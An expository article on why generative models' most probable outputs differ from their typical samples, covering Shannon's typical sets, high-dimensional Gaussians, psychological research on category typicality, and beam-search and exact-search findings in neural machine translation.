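# Most probable outputs of generative models and their typical samples

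## Modes, samples and typical sets

A generative model is a computer program that produces new texts, images or sounds resembling a collection of examples. Its designers treat the examples as random draws from an unknown probability distribution and adjust the program's internal numbers until its own distribution is close to the unknown one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text, which engineers fit by making a large body of existing text as probable as they can.

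Given such a distribution, one can draw an output at random according to the probabilities, which gives a sample, or look for the single most probable output, the mode. The mode is often very different from the samples, not just a less noisy version of them. The most probable translation of a sentence can be an empty string, and the most probable continuation of a story can be one sentence repeated, even in models whose samples read well enough. Part of this difference comes from elementary probability and would remain if the model were perfect.

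### Four families of model

Autoregressive language models write text from left to right. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, a neural network computes one score z for every entry v in the vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

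The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A language model can therefore be used to compute the exact probability of any text.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers, usually from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, into an image in a single pass. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Engineers train the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to make the discriminator err more, then discard the discriminator. Sampling takes little compute, but a GAN gives no probability for an output. Finding the probability of a given image would require adding up the probabilities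 of all the random inputs that lead to it or near it, and the generator offers no practical way to do this.

Normalizing flows also turn Gaussian noise into data, but every operation in the network must be reversible, so each image comes from exactly one list of noise values. These models treat images as continuous data. A single point in a continuous space has probability zero, so the relevant quantity is density, the probability per unit of volume. A flow computes an image's density exactly by running the network backwards to recover the noise, taking the density of that noise, and correcting for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that point.

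To build a diffusion model, designers add a little Gaussian noise to a training picture repeatedly, often over about 1,000 steps, until only noise is left, and train a network to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts with fresh noise and applies the learned steps in reverse order. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels is a list of about 3.1 million numbers, as Aboulalaâ points out, and the noise is a list of the same length. The network does not output a density, but researchers can compute a lower bound on it. They can also approximate it by running a version of the reverse process without randomness and tracking how it stretches space, much as with a flow, which takes many passes through the network.

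The "most probable output" thus has a definite meaning for a language model or a flow, but is harder to define for the other two. Even when the meaning is definite, the output can be hard to find. A language model can score any given text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, too many to score them all.

### Searching for the mode

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, can miss the mode. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each two-token text that begins with A has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so the resulting text has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text one-sixth as probable as the mode. Beam search comes closer by keeping the few most probable partial texts at each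 step. Keeping two is enough to find the mode in this example, but beam search can also miss it in other cases.

The user need not want the mode. Aboulalaâ writes, "There is no 'best' word supplied by the model." The network outputs a distribution over words, and choosing one of them is a separate decision that needs its own criterion.

The mode can also differ from the mean, which is the average of all outputs weighted by their probabilities. The two coincide for a single bell curve, but if a distribution has two separate peaks, the mean may lie between them, where hardly any samples fall. For sentences or coin tosses, the mean is not a possible output. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the mean is 0.8.

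### Entropy and temperature

The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log₂ p if one measures in bits. An outcome with probability one half has a surprise of one bit; one with probability 1/1024 has ten. Entropy is the average surprise of a sample:

H = − Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The formula comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory. Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, it is the only measure of uncertainty that meets three conditions: it changes smoothly with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it gives the same total when a choice is split into two successive choices. He gave that proof little weight and thought the formula's real justification lay in its implications. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and it is highest when all outcomes are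 equally likely.

Temperature is the usual control over how spread out a language model's choices are. The program divides every score by a number T before it applies the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at T = 0.5, and about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, which gives greedy decoding. As T grows, the probabilities become equal. Because the rescaling happens one token at a time, a temperature near zero yields the greedy text, which is not necessarily the mode of the distribution over whole texts. In the example with A and B, it leads to A.

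Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, while the Chinese company DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for one of its open models, to avoid endless repetition at lower values and incoherence at higher ones. Several of the newest models no longer let users change the temperature.

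### Shannon's typical sequences

Entropy is the average surprise, or negative log probability, of a sample, and nearly every long sample has close to the average surprise per symbol. Shannon's argument starts with a source that emits N symbols independently. Nearly every long message contains about p₁N occurrences of the first symbol, p₂N of the second, and so on, where pᵢ is the probability of symbol i. The message's probability is therefore roughly p₁^(p₁N) × p₂^(p₂N) × …, which equals 2^(−NH), where H is the entropy per symbol in bits.

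In the exact version, one picks two tolerances, as small as one likes. For every length N beyond some point, the sequences then fall into two classes. One class has a total probability below the first tolerance. In the other class, every sequence x satisfies

| −(1/N) log₂ p(x) − H | < ε

where ε is the second tolerance. The sequences that satisfy the inequality are the typical set. Shannon added a count. Arrange all sequences of length N in order of decreasing probability, and take them from the top until they add up to some share of the total, say half, or 99%. The number one has to take grows like 2^(NH) whichever share one chose. For most purposes, he concluded, one can treat long messages as if there were just 2^(NH) of them, all equally probable.

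The mode comes first when sequences are ranked from most to least probable. It therefore belongs to the smallest set of sequences that holds 99% of the probability, but removing it would barely change the set's total probability.

Typical sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only regularities that span up to about eight letters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of a hundred characters, and at that redundancy only about 10^72 of them are typical English.

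Shannon proved the theorem for ergodic sources, in which all long outputs have the same statistics. He contrasted these with mixed sources, which choose one of several component sources at the start and use it throughout. A language model that writes a sonnet on one draw and computer code on the next looks more like a mixed source. The surprise of its samples may cluster around several values, so a sonnet can be typical of sonnets even if its surprise is far from the model's overall average.

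### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

*Typical Sets and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Carpenter, 2017), a case study for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, considers a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most probable sequence is a hundred heads, because each toss is more likely to land heads than tails. Its probability is 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−10. That is about a trillion times the probability of any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails, which is 0.8^80 × 0.2^20, or about 2 × 10^−22.

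But about 5 × 10^20 sequences have 80 heads and 20 tails. The course notes *Typical Sets* multiply this number by the probability of each sequence to get a nearly 10% chance of exactly 80 heads. Sequences with 81 heads are each four times as probable, but there are only 20/81 as many of them, so the chance of 81 heads is about 0.99 times the chance of 80. Each further head reduces the number of sequences by more than a factor of four, so the chance keeps falling up to a hundred heads, which only one sequence has. When Carpenter simulated a million runs of a hundred tosses, the number of heads ranged from 59 to 96, and 99% of the runs had between 69 and 90.

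The Shannon entropy of one toss is 0.72 bits, and a sequence with exactly 80 heads in 100 tosses has a surprise of 0.72 bits per toss. The all-heads sequence, which is the mode, has a surprise of 0.32 bits per toss. This gap of 0.40 bits is the same at any length, but the standard deviation of the surprise per toss falls from 0.08 bits for 100 tosses to 0.008 for 10,000. The mode therefore lies further outside the range that samples cover as the output gets longer.

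Lowering the temperature brings the mode and typical samples closer together by biasing the coin further towards heads. At T = 0.5 the coin lands heads 94% of the time, and a hundred heads in a row has a chance of about 0.2%. At T = 0.25 it lands heads 99.6% of the time, and the all-heads sequence turns up in about 68% of trials. The mode is then the typical output, but of a different distribution from the original. Even without a temperature change, the mode and a sample will mostly agree when a model is nearly certain of every token, as after "The capital of France is".

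The coin example shows only that samples miss the mode, and nothing in Shannon's theorem makes the mode a bad output. Aboulalaâ separates the question of probability from the question of what a reader wants from a text. Researchers have since used the theorem to explain why searching for high-probability text produces bad text and why image models assign odd probabilities to some pictures. In each case, the step from "atypical" to "bad" or "odd" requires a separate argument.

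### A Gaussian in a thousand dimensions

Continuous data behave the same way. A thousand numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 form a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The density is highest at the origin, which is both the mode and the mean. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of a thousand squares that average 1 each, so it is about 1,000, and the distance is about √1,000, or 31.6 standard deviations. About 99% of samples lie between 29.8 and 33.4 standard deviations from the origin. Fewer than one in 10^138 is less than half the typical distance from the mode.

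For a standard normal distribution in a thousand dimensions, the density at the origin is about e^500, or 10^217, times the density at a typical sample. But there is far more volume away from the origin, since doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^1000. The probability of landing at distance r is proportional to r^999 × exp(−r²/2), where the first factor comes from the volume and the second from the density. This product peaks at r = √999, so samples concentrate in a thin shell near that radius, far from the origin. Carpenter concludes that the average member of a population is an outlier, because it is rare for so many features to be close to average at once.

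A user of Stan's forum, in *Concentration of measure and typical sets*, objected to the statement that samples concentrate into a narrow band as dimensions grow, since the width of the band does not shrink to zero. The objection is correct, because the standard deviation of the distance settles at about 0.7. The band is still thin compared with its radius, which keeps growing.

Whether the typical set excludes the mode also depends on the number of dimensions. In *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman drew 10,000 points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian. Their average log density was −14.18 and the highest was −9.62, so none reached the mode, where the log density is −9.19. But the band within 5 of the average, which contains 97% of the samples, also contains the mode. By a hundred dimensions, a typical set that covers nearly all the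 samples no longer includes the mode. Gelman also notes that Shannon defined the typical set for long sequences of draws, whereas statisticians apply the term to single points with many coordinates, which is how people use it for images.

### The mode depends on what one counts

Density is probability per unit of volume, so both the density and its peak, the mode, depend on the scale in use. Let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let y = e^x, which has a log-normal distribution. The density of y is the density of x divided by y, because the exponential crowds small values together and spreads large ones out. The mode of x is 0, and e^0 = 1, but the density of y peaks at e^−1, about 0.37. The probability of falling within a given range is the same on both scales, so the median of x, which is 0, corresponds to the median of y, which is 1, but the mean of y is about 1.65.

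If we take the exponential of every coordinate of a thousand-dimensional standard normal, the new mode corresponds to the point where every original coordinate is −1. That point lies 31.6 standard deviations from the old mode, about as far away as an ordinary sample. The typical set depends on the coordinates too. Michael Betancourt, who has written widely on Stan's sampling method, had described it as independent of them. Gelman disagrees, though a reader replied that the set can be defined in a way that restores the independence. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because each version of the typical set holds nearly all the probability, so any two versions must share nearly all of it, even when the modes are far apart.

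The most probable picture therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Pixel brightness can be stored on a linear scale or on the compressed scale that screens use, and the picture with the highest density on one scale may not have the highest density on the other. A flow also changes coordinates, so the picture it makes from the most probable noise, a list of zeros, may not be the one with the highest density.

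This problem does not arise for strings of text, because each string has a probability rather than a density. But the most probable outcome still depends on whether strings are considered individually or in groups. With the biased coin, the most probable sequence is a hundred heads, but the most probable number of heads is 80. In language, several strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives the string "Sydney." a probability of 0.2 and each of seven wordings of the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.1. The most probable string is wrong, but the most probable answer is Canberra, with a total probability of 0.7.

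The minimum Bayes risk rule accounts for this by selecting the text most similar, on average, to the model's samples, using a similarity measure the user supplies. If the measure counts only exact matches, the rule returns the mode. Aboulalaâ takes this as the reason maximizing probability is the wrong objective for text, since exact matching treats a near-paraphrase as no better than nonsense. If the measure compares answers, the rule returns one of the strings about Canberra.

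But no way of grouping strings guarantees that the most probable answer is true. If the training text had led the model to put 0.7 on Sydney, minimum Bayes risk would return Sydney. The training objective has no term that refers to the world, as Aboulalaâ stresses, so even a model whose probabilities perfectly match next-token frequencies may give a false statement a high probability because people often write it.

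## What people take as the best example of a category, 1968 to 2017

People treat some members of a category as better examples of it than others, a quality psychologists call typicality. American students rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, and Labradors as more typical dogs than poodles. Psychologists usually measure typicality by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well an item fits their idea of the category. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports that these ratings predict a good deal of other behaviour. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. They are more likely to name typical members when they list a category, and they more readily assume that a new fact about a typical member is true of all the others.

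The best example of a category might be its average member, the member that best serves the category's purpose (an ideal), or a member that exaggerates what sets the category apart from its neighbours (a caricature). It might also be the member people meet most often, which is the closest thing to a mode in everyday categories. Psychologists have found evidence for the first three, but their results on frequency conflict.

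### The average member

In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968), Michael Posner and Steven Keele made prototype patterns by placing nine dots on a 30-by-30 grid, then moved the dots at random to make distorted copies of each pattern. Participants learned to sort the copies of several prototypes into groups without seeing the prototypes. Afterwards they classified the prototypes about as accurately as the copies they had studied, and more accurately than other new copies, so they had learned something about the centre of each group.

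Posner and Keele built their groups around a centre, but nobody designed everyday categories such as furniture or fruit that way. Many philosophers and psychologists assumed that the members of such a category share a set of defining features and therefore all belong to it equally. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested an alternative from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had compared the things a word covers to a family, in which each member shares some features with some of the others but few or no features are common to all of them.

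Rosch and Mervis chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and twenty items from each, ranging from the most typical to the least. Fruit ran from orange and apple down to tomato and olive. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes, with twenty students for each item. Then they counted how many of the category's twenty items had each attribute and added up the counts:

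family resemblance of an item = Σ n_a, over all attributes a of the item

Here n_a is the number of items in the category that have attribute a. An attribute that eighteen fruits share adds 18 to each of their scores, while one that only the coconut has adds 1 to the coconut's score.

Ranking the items by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality. The rank correlations (1 would mean identical orders) ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. They hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis replaced each count with its logarithm, which reduces the weight of widely shared attributes.

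Hardly any attribute belonged to every member of a category. Four of the categories had one such attribute and two had none, and the one for fruit, "you eat it", applies to many other things. But the most typical members had a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. Rosch and Mervis think people so often insist that all members of a category must have something in common because they think of its best examples when they hear its name.

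These correlations cannot show that shared attributes make an item typical, because people learned both the attributes and the categories before the experiment. So Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings. One was JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. M and Q each occur in five of the strings and J and S in only one, so the family resemblance scores are 15, 19, 21, 21, 19 and 15. The experimenters shuffled the letters within each string to hide the pattern. Participants learned to tell sets built this way from sets that shared no letters with them. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the two central strings and 5.5 on the two outermost ones. Even after practice, they recognised the central strings faster, in 560 milliseconds against 692, and they ranked them as the best examples.

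All six strings appeared equally often, so item frequency cannot explain why participants preferred the centre. For ordinary categories, Rosch and Mervis cite their own unpublished work with a colleague, which found no correlation between an item's frequency and its typicality. A rare item can still be made up of attributes that most other members have.

Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, review studies of semantic dementia, a brain disease that destroys people's knowledge of what things are. Patients forget atypical members of a category sooner than typical ones. When asked to draw animals from memory, they leave the hump off a camel and the horn off a rhinoceros, and one patient drew a duck with four legs. In each case, the patient drew what most animals have instead of what is particular to that animal.

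People also find average faces attractive. In 1990, Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman used a computer to blend photographs of as many as 32 students' faces at a time. Judges found the blends of 16 and 32 faces more attractive than most of the individual faces. This supports the average as a best example less strongly than the letter strings do, because an attractive face need not be a typical one, and blending also smooths out blemishes.

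### Ideals

Some categories exist only because someone has a goal. Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common except that people would want to save them from a burning house. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou named such groups ad hoc categories. His broader term, goal-derived categories, also covers those that people use often enough to remember, such as foods to eat on a diet. *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou 2026) defines an ideal as a feature that a member should have to serve the category's goal as well as possible. The ideal for foods to eat on a diet is zero calories. Few if any foods meet it, so people judge the members by a standard at or beyond the edge of the category.

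In 1985 Barsalou tested whether ideals explain typicality better than the average does. He had people rate members of common categories, such as vegetables, and of goal-derived ones, such as diet foods. To measure how close an item was to the average, he collected ratings of its similarity to each of the other members. For ideals, people rated items on a dimension that mattered to the goal, such as how many calories a food has. The third measure was frequency of instantiation, which is people's estimate of how often they come across an item as a member of the category. For celery as a diet food, that means how often they eat it to lose weight rather than how often they see it.

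People tend to encounter the best members of a category most often, so the three measures overlap. Barsalou therefore used partial correlations, which show how closely two measures are related after removing the effect of the others. Similarity to the average was the strongest predictor of typicality in common categories, but it did not predict typicality in goal-derived ones. Similarity to ideals and frequency of instantiation predicted typicality to about the same extent in both kinds of category. For vegetables, the ideal was to be as nutritious as possible, and similarity to that ideal predicted typicality alongside similarity to the average.

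Barsalou's first experiment could show only correlations, so in the second he taught people new categories to control what they learned. Both the average and the ideal affected which members people considered typical, and typicality in the same category could depend on the average in one context and the ideal in another. He concluded that people build a ranking of members when they need it rather than looking up a fixed one in memory.

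Later studies extended the result to personality traits and consumer products. Barsalou now holds that ideals shape all categories and that family resemblance matters mainly for the common ones.

In his own data, the average still mattered more in common categories, but this is not always true. The anthropologist Scott Atran showed 104 pictures of Central American birds to the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala and to students at the University of Michigan. For both groups, small perching birds like sparrows were the most similar to birds in general. The students also named them as the truest birds, but the Itzaj chose the wild turkey, which they said was beautiful and had tasty meat.

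Lynch, Coley and Medin ran a similar comparison within one city. Using Rosch and Mervis's instructions, they asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area and 20 students to rate 48 species by how good an example of a tree each was. They took the height of each species from field guides. In an earlier task, the experts had sorted cards with the species' names into piles. The researchers measured a species' central tendency by its average distance from all the others in these sortings, and its weediness by the number of experts who put it in a pile of "weed trees". Weed trees grow fast, have weak wood, drop branches and come up where nobody wants them.

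The experts' typicality ratings had partial correlations of −0.59 with weediness, 0.54 with height, and 0.35 in absolute value with central tendency. Together with frequency and familiarity, these measures explained 69% of the variation in the experts' ratings, or 65% without central tendency. The students' ratings depended almost entirely on which trees they knew, with a partial correlation of 0.88. They ranked the Amur maple first although few of them had heard of it, probably because they had heard of other maples. The experts, who knew that it grows to about 17 feet, ranked it 46th out of 48.

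Lynch and colleagues conclude that the best examples of a tree are species of extreme height, not average height. Their own list of species supports a milder claim, that experts clearly rated short trees lower but did not pick the tallest species as their best examples. The experts' top ten average about 60 feet, against 51 for all 48 species and 29 for the bottom ten. But the experts ranked the two tallest species, the eastern cottonwood at 88 feet and the little-leaf linden at 85, 29th and 22nd. Weediness might explain the cottonwood's rank, but nobody called the linden a weed.

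Frequency had a partial correlation of only 0.09 with the experts' ratings once the other measures were held constant. The tree they rated highest, the white oak, scored zero in the counts of street trees that Lynch and colleagues took from two suburbs. The most common tree in those counts, the American elm, came fifth in the ratings. The counts left out parks and private gardens, so they are a rough guide to what the experts saw at work.

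The experts all worked with trees in the same metropolitan area, but they did not all agree on the best examples. Weediness mattered most in the ratings of the ten park maintenance workers, and height added nothing reliable. For the nine landscapers and five taxonomists, height mattered most, followed by weediness. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that what people do with trees affects which tree they consider the best example.

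### Caricatures and contrast with rivals

Weediness fits Barsalou's account of ideals because it makes a tree worse for the people who look after it. The purpose of height is less clear. It may be shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height matters because it separates trees from shrubs, but height correlated with typicality over its whole range, not only near the point where a tree might pass for a shrub.

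If height matters because it distinguishes trees from their neighbours, then a very tall tree resembles a caricature more than an ideal. Rosch and Mervis had already made a place for contrast of this kind. They expected the best examples to share the most attributes with their own category and the fewest with others. An earlier measure, cue validity, combines the two conditions:

cue validity = frequency of the cue in the category / frequency of the cue in all relevant categories

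If nine birds and one fish in a collection are yellow, the cue validity of yellow for birds is 0.9. Attributes that are common inside a category and rare outside it have the highest cue validity.

To test the second condition, Rosch and Mervis showed people pictures of fifteen chairs and fifteen cars and counted how many attributes each one shared with the nearest rival categories (sofas, stools and cushions for chairs; trucks, buses and motorcycles for cars). The more attributes a picture shared with the rivals, the less typical people found it, with rank correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars. But members most like their own category also tend to be least like its rivals, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of contrast with rivals from the effect of closeness to the category's average.

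Rosch and Mervis used letter strings to separate the effect of resemblance within a category from that of contrast with another category. They gave every string in one category the same family resemblance score, but varied how many of its five letters also appeared in a contrasting category, from none to all five. Contrast alone was enough to make some strings better examples than others. On a scale where higher was better, participants gave the strings with the least overlap 5.3 and those with the most 1.8. The strings with the most overlap also took longer to learn, with 12.6 errors on average against 7.1 for those with the least.

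In another test, learning a second set moved the best example away from the centre of the first, though not clearly as far as the edge. Participants learned the set that runs from JXPHM to QBLFS together with one that contained every letter of QBLFS and none of JXPHM. They rated the three strings farther from the second set much more typical than the three nearer to it, whereas people who had learned the first set alone treated the two halves alike. Among the three farther strings, the one closest to the centre had the most family resemblance but also the most overlap with the second set, and ratings of the three did not differ reliably. Only ten people took part in this version.

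Research on faces gives the clearest examples of deliberate exaggeration. In 1987, Gillian Rhodes, Susan Brennan and Susan Carey reported on a computer program that compared a line drawing of a face with an average face and enlarged the differences. People recognised caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate drawings, and were slowest to recognise drawings shifted towards the average. People may therefore remember a face mainly by how it differs from other faces. Recognising someone quickly is a different task from judging how well a picture resembles them, and participants in the same study chose a drawing with only slight exaggeration as the best likeness.

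In 1994, David Perrett, Keith May and Sakiko Yoshikawa used the same technique to question the claim that attractive faces are average. They averaged the faces of a group of women, then averaged only the most attractive ones. People preferred the average of the attractive faces, and liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the average of the whole group. Average faces can therefore be attractive, as Langlois and Roggman had found, without being the most attractive.

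Tyler Davis and Bradley Love reported in 2010 that people who learned to tell categories apart remembered the average member of a category as more different from the rival category than it was. When an experiment asks people to describe the average of a category, their descriptions may therefore include some caricature.

### Whether one item can stand for a category

In the account that Posner and Keele made popular, people summarise the members of a category they have met as a prototype, a single real or imagined item that stands for the category, and compare new items with it. In exemplar theories, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer put forward in 1978, people instead remember the individual members and judge a new item by its total similarity to all of them.

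Both theories explain the dot patterns. An unseen prototype is close to many of the distorted copies that people have stored, so its total similarity is high even if they never worked out an average. Dieciuc and Folstein note that exemplar theories, like prototype theories, often predict that items near the centre of a category will be easiest to classify. So high ratings for a central item do not show that it is what people have in mind.

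Prototype and exemplar theories give different answers when a category has more than one cluster. Suppose its four members have sizes 0, 1, 9 and 10, and similarity falls off with distance d as e^(−d), as many exemplar models assume. The average size is 5, so a simple prototype theory makes an item of size 5 the best example. That item's total similarity to the four members is only about 0.05, while each actual member scores about 1.37. On the exemplar theory, no single item represents the whole category well, and the best choice is one item from each cluster. If the sizes are 4, 5 and 6 instead, 5 is the best example on both theories.

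Psychologists also disagree about whether typicality stays the same from one occasion to the next. In a 2011 study by Kim and Murphy, people who took on a different point of view changed their minds about what was ideal but not about what was typical, which fits the idea that typicality depends on the average. Barsalou and others argue that concepts have no fixed core and that typicality changes with the situation. Dieciuc and Folstein think the two sides are describing different things. Long experience of which features go together leaves a stable structure in memory, which they call structural typicality. When people have a task to do, they draw on parts of that knowledge, and how well an item suits the task is its functional typicality. A tree usually resembles a bush more than a car, but someone who needs a heavy object to tie a rope to may group the tree with the car.

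Their proposal explains why people rate robins highly when they see only the word "bird", and why they rate diet foods by how close the foods come to an ideal. It explains the Chicago tree experts' ratings less well. The experts answered the same plain question as the students, without being given a task, and still rated trees by how much trouble they cause. If the experts' years of work had changed the stable structure, then goals as well as shared features can shape that structure.

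### What people call normal

In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked participants about everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. Some participants estimated the average amount, others the ideal amount, and others the normal amount. The normal amount tended to lie between the average and the ideal, so people's idea of what is normal mixes what is common with what is good.

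Judging what is normal differs from rating how well an item represents its category. Bear and Knobe also asked about amounts, where the average and the ideal lie on a single scale. Their result still agrees with Barsalou's finding that both the average and the ideal affect typicality in common categories. It also means that "normal" can be a misleading word for what most people do. For example, people thought the normal amount of television was less than the average person watches.

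## Beam search and the empty translation, 2014 to 2021

Much of the evidence that a model's most probable output can be bad comes from machine translation. Neural translation took off in 2014 with work by Ilya Sutskever, Dzmitry Bahdanau and others. Their networks read a sentence in one language and write its translation in another the way a language model writes text, except that each token's probability also depends on the source sentence.

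Translation models are trained to make a large collection of human translations as probable as possible, so it seemed natural to translate a new sentence by looking for its most probable translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) defines the task this way. Choosing the most probable output works well for naming the animal in a photograph, where only one label is right. But a sentence can have thousands of acceptable translations, and the probability is divided among them.

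### Beam search step by step

Suppose a network translates the French "Merci beaucoup" with these made-up probabilities:

| Text so far | Probabilities of the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Thanks 0.40, Many 0.30, end 0.25 |
| Thanks | a 0.5, very 0.3, end 0.2 |
| Thanks a | lot 0.9 |
| Thanks a lot | end 0.9 |
| Many | thanks 0.9 |
| Many thanks | end 0.8, indeed 0.2 |

Greedy decoding takes "Thanks", then "a", then "lot", then the end token. The probability of "Thanks a lot" is 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.162.

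A beam search of width two keeps both "Thanks" (0.40) and "Many" (0.30) after the first step. It extends each with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the two most probable results, "Many thanks" (0.27) and "Thanks a" (0.20). After the third step, the beam holds "Many thanks" with the end token (0.216) and "Thanks a lot" without one (0.18). The search stops when the most probable text in the beam is complete, because further tokens can only lower the probability of the others. It returns "Many thanks", which is more probable than the greedy translation.

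With a width of three, the search also keeps the end token after the first step, which gives an empty translation with a probability of 0.25. After the next step, "Many thanks" is ahead at 0.27, but adding the end token lowers its probability to 0.216, so the search returns the empty translation. This is the mode of the distribution, and the narrower beam missed it only because it discarded it after the first step. Real networks give the empty translation a probability much lower than 0.25, but real sentences are also much longer, which lowers the probability of their full translations.

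### Wider beams, worse translations

Earlier statistical systems, which assembled translations from stored phrases, also used beam search. A wider beam usually made their translations more probable and better, with diminishing returns. Researchers expected the same from neural networks. *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes quality as rising with beam width and then leveling off.

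Narrow beams improved translation quality, which is usually measured by BLEU. This score, from 0 to 100, is based on the short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), a beam of three scored 21.6 against 20.7 for greedy decoding, and a well-tuned beam gained more than one point.

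Koehn and Knowles then varied the beam width for eight language pairs, using systems that the University of Edinburgh had built for the 2016 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. In almost every case, quality rose to a peak and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. They attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations. Length normalization, a common remedy that divides the logarithm of a translation's probability by its length, raised the best score for five of the eight pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond that. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its name.

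### Copied sentences in the training data

The wider beams found translations with higher probability, so the probabilities were a flawed guide to quality. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, traced part of the problem to the training data, much of which comes from the web. In two standard datasets, English–German and English–French, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were mostly copies of the source sentence.

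Ott and colleagues discovered by accident that some sampled translations were copies of the source sentence. When they plotted the probability of sampled translations against their BLEU scores, they noticed a cluster with very high probability and very low scores. For one English sentence about a television series, these samples repeated the English almost word for word.

They then added copies at random to a training set that had none and trained models on the result. With 1% copies, a beam of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points. With 10%, scores fell by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding).

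Copying affects wide beams most because a copy is improbable only at its start. The network gives the first copied token a low probability, about equal to the frequency of copies in the training data, but after about three copied tokens it predicts each next one with near certainty. A narrow beam discards the copy at the first token, while a wide beam may keep it long enough for it to overtake the genuine translations, whose probability continues to fall with every word.

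Removing bad sentence pairs from the training data and blocking outputs that overlapped heavily with the source greatly reduced the damage from wider beams. On a small clean set, BLEU even rose as the beam widened. Ott and colleagues attribute the damage only partly to noise. They also point out that a perfect model might return a copy of the source if copying were more frequent than any single good translation.

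### Searching for the true mode

Beam search is not guaranteed to find the mode, so these experiments could not show what the mode was. Stahlberg and Byrne found it exactly in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Their method uses the fact that adding a token always lowers a text's probability. If a partial translation is already less probable than some complete one, no translation that begins with it can be the mode.

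The program first runs an ordinary beam search and records the probability of the result as the score to beat. It then extends one partial translation at a time, abandons it when its probability falls below that score, and raises the score whenever it finds a more probable complete translation. It tries the end token first at each step, because finding a complete translation early lets it abandon more partial translations.

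In the "Merci beaucoup" example, the score to beat is 0.216. The empty translation, which is just the end token, scores 0.25 and becomes the new score to beat. "Thanks" has a probability of 0.40, so the program checks its continuations, but they all fall to 0.20 or less. "Many thanks" reaches 0.27 but falls to 0.216 with the end token. No other text is left to check, so the empty translation is the mode.

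Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English–German test set. Their translation model was a Transformer, the type of network that most language models now use.

| Method | BLEU | Length compared with reference | Mode missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
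| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The most probable output was an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and the search still failed to find the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences.

Most of these misses were lucky because they avoided an empty translation. Beam search with a width of 10 missed the mode for 57.7% of sentences. The mode was empty for 51.8% of sentences, and beam search never returned an empty translation. Among the sentences with a non-empty mode, it missed the mode for only about one in eight.

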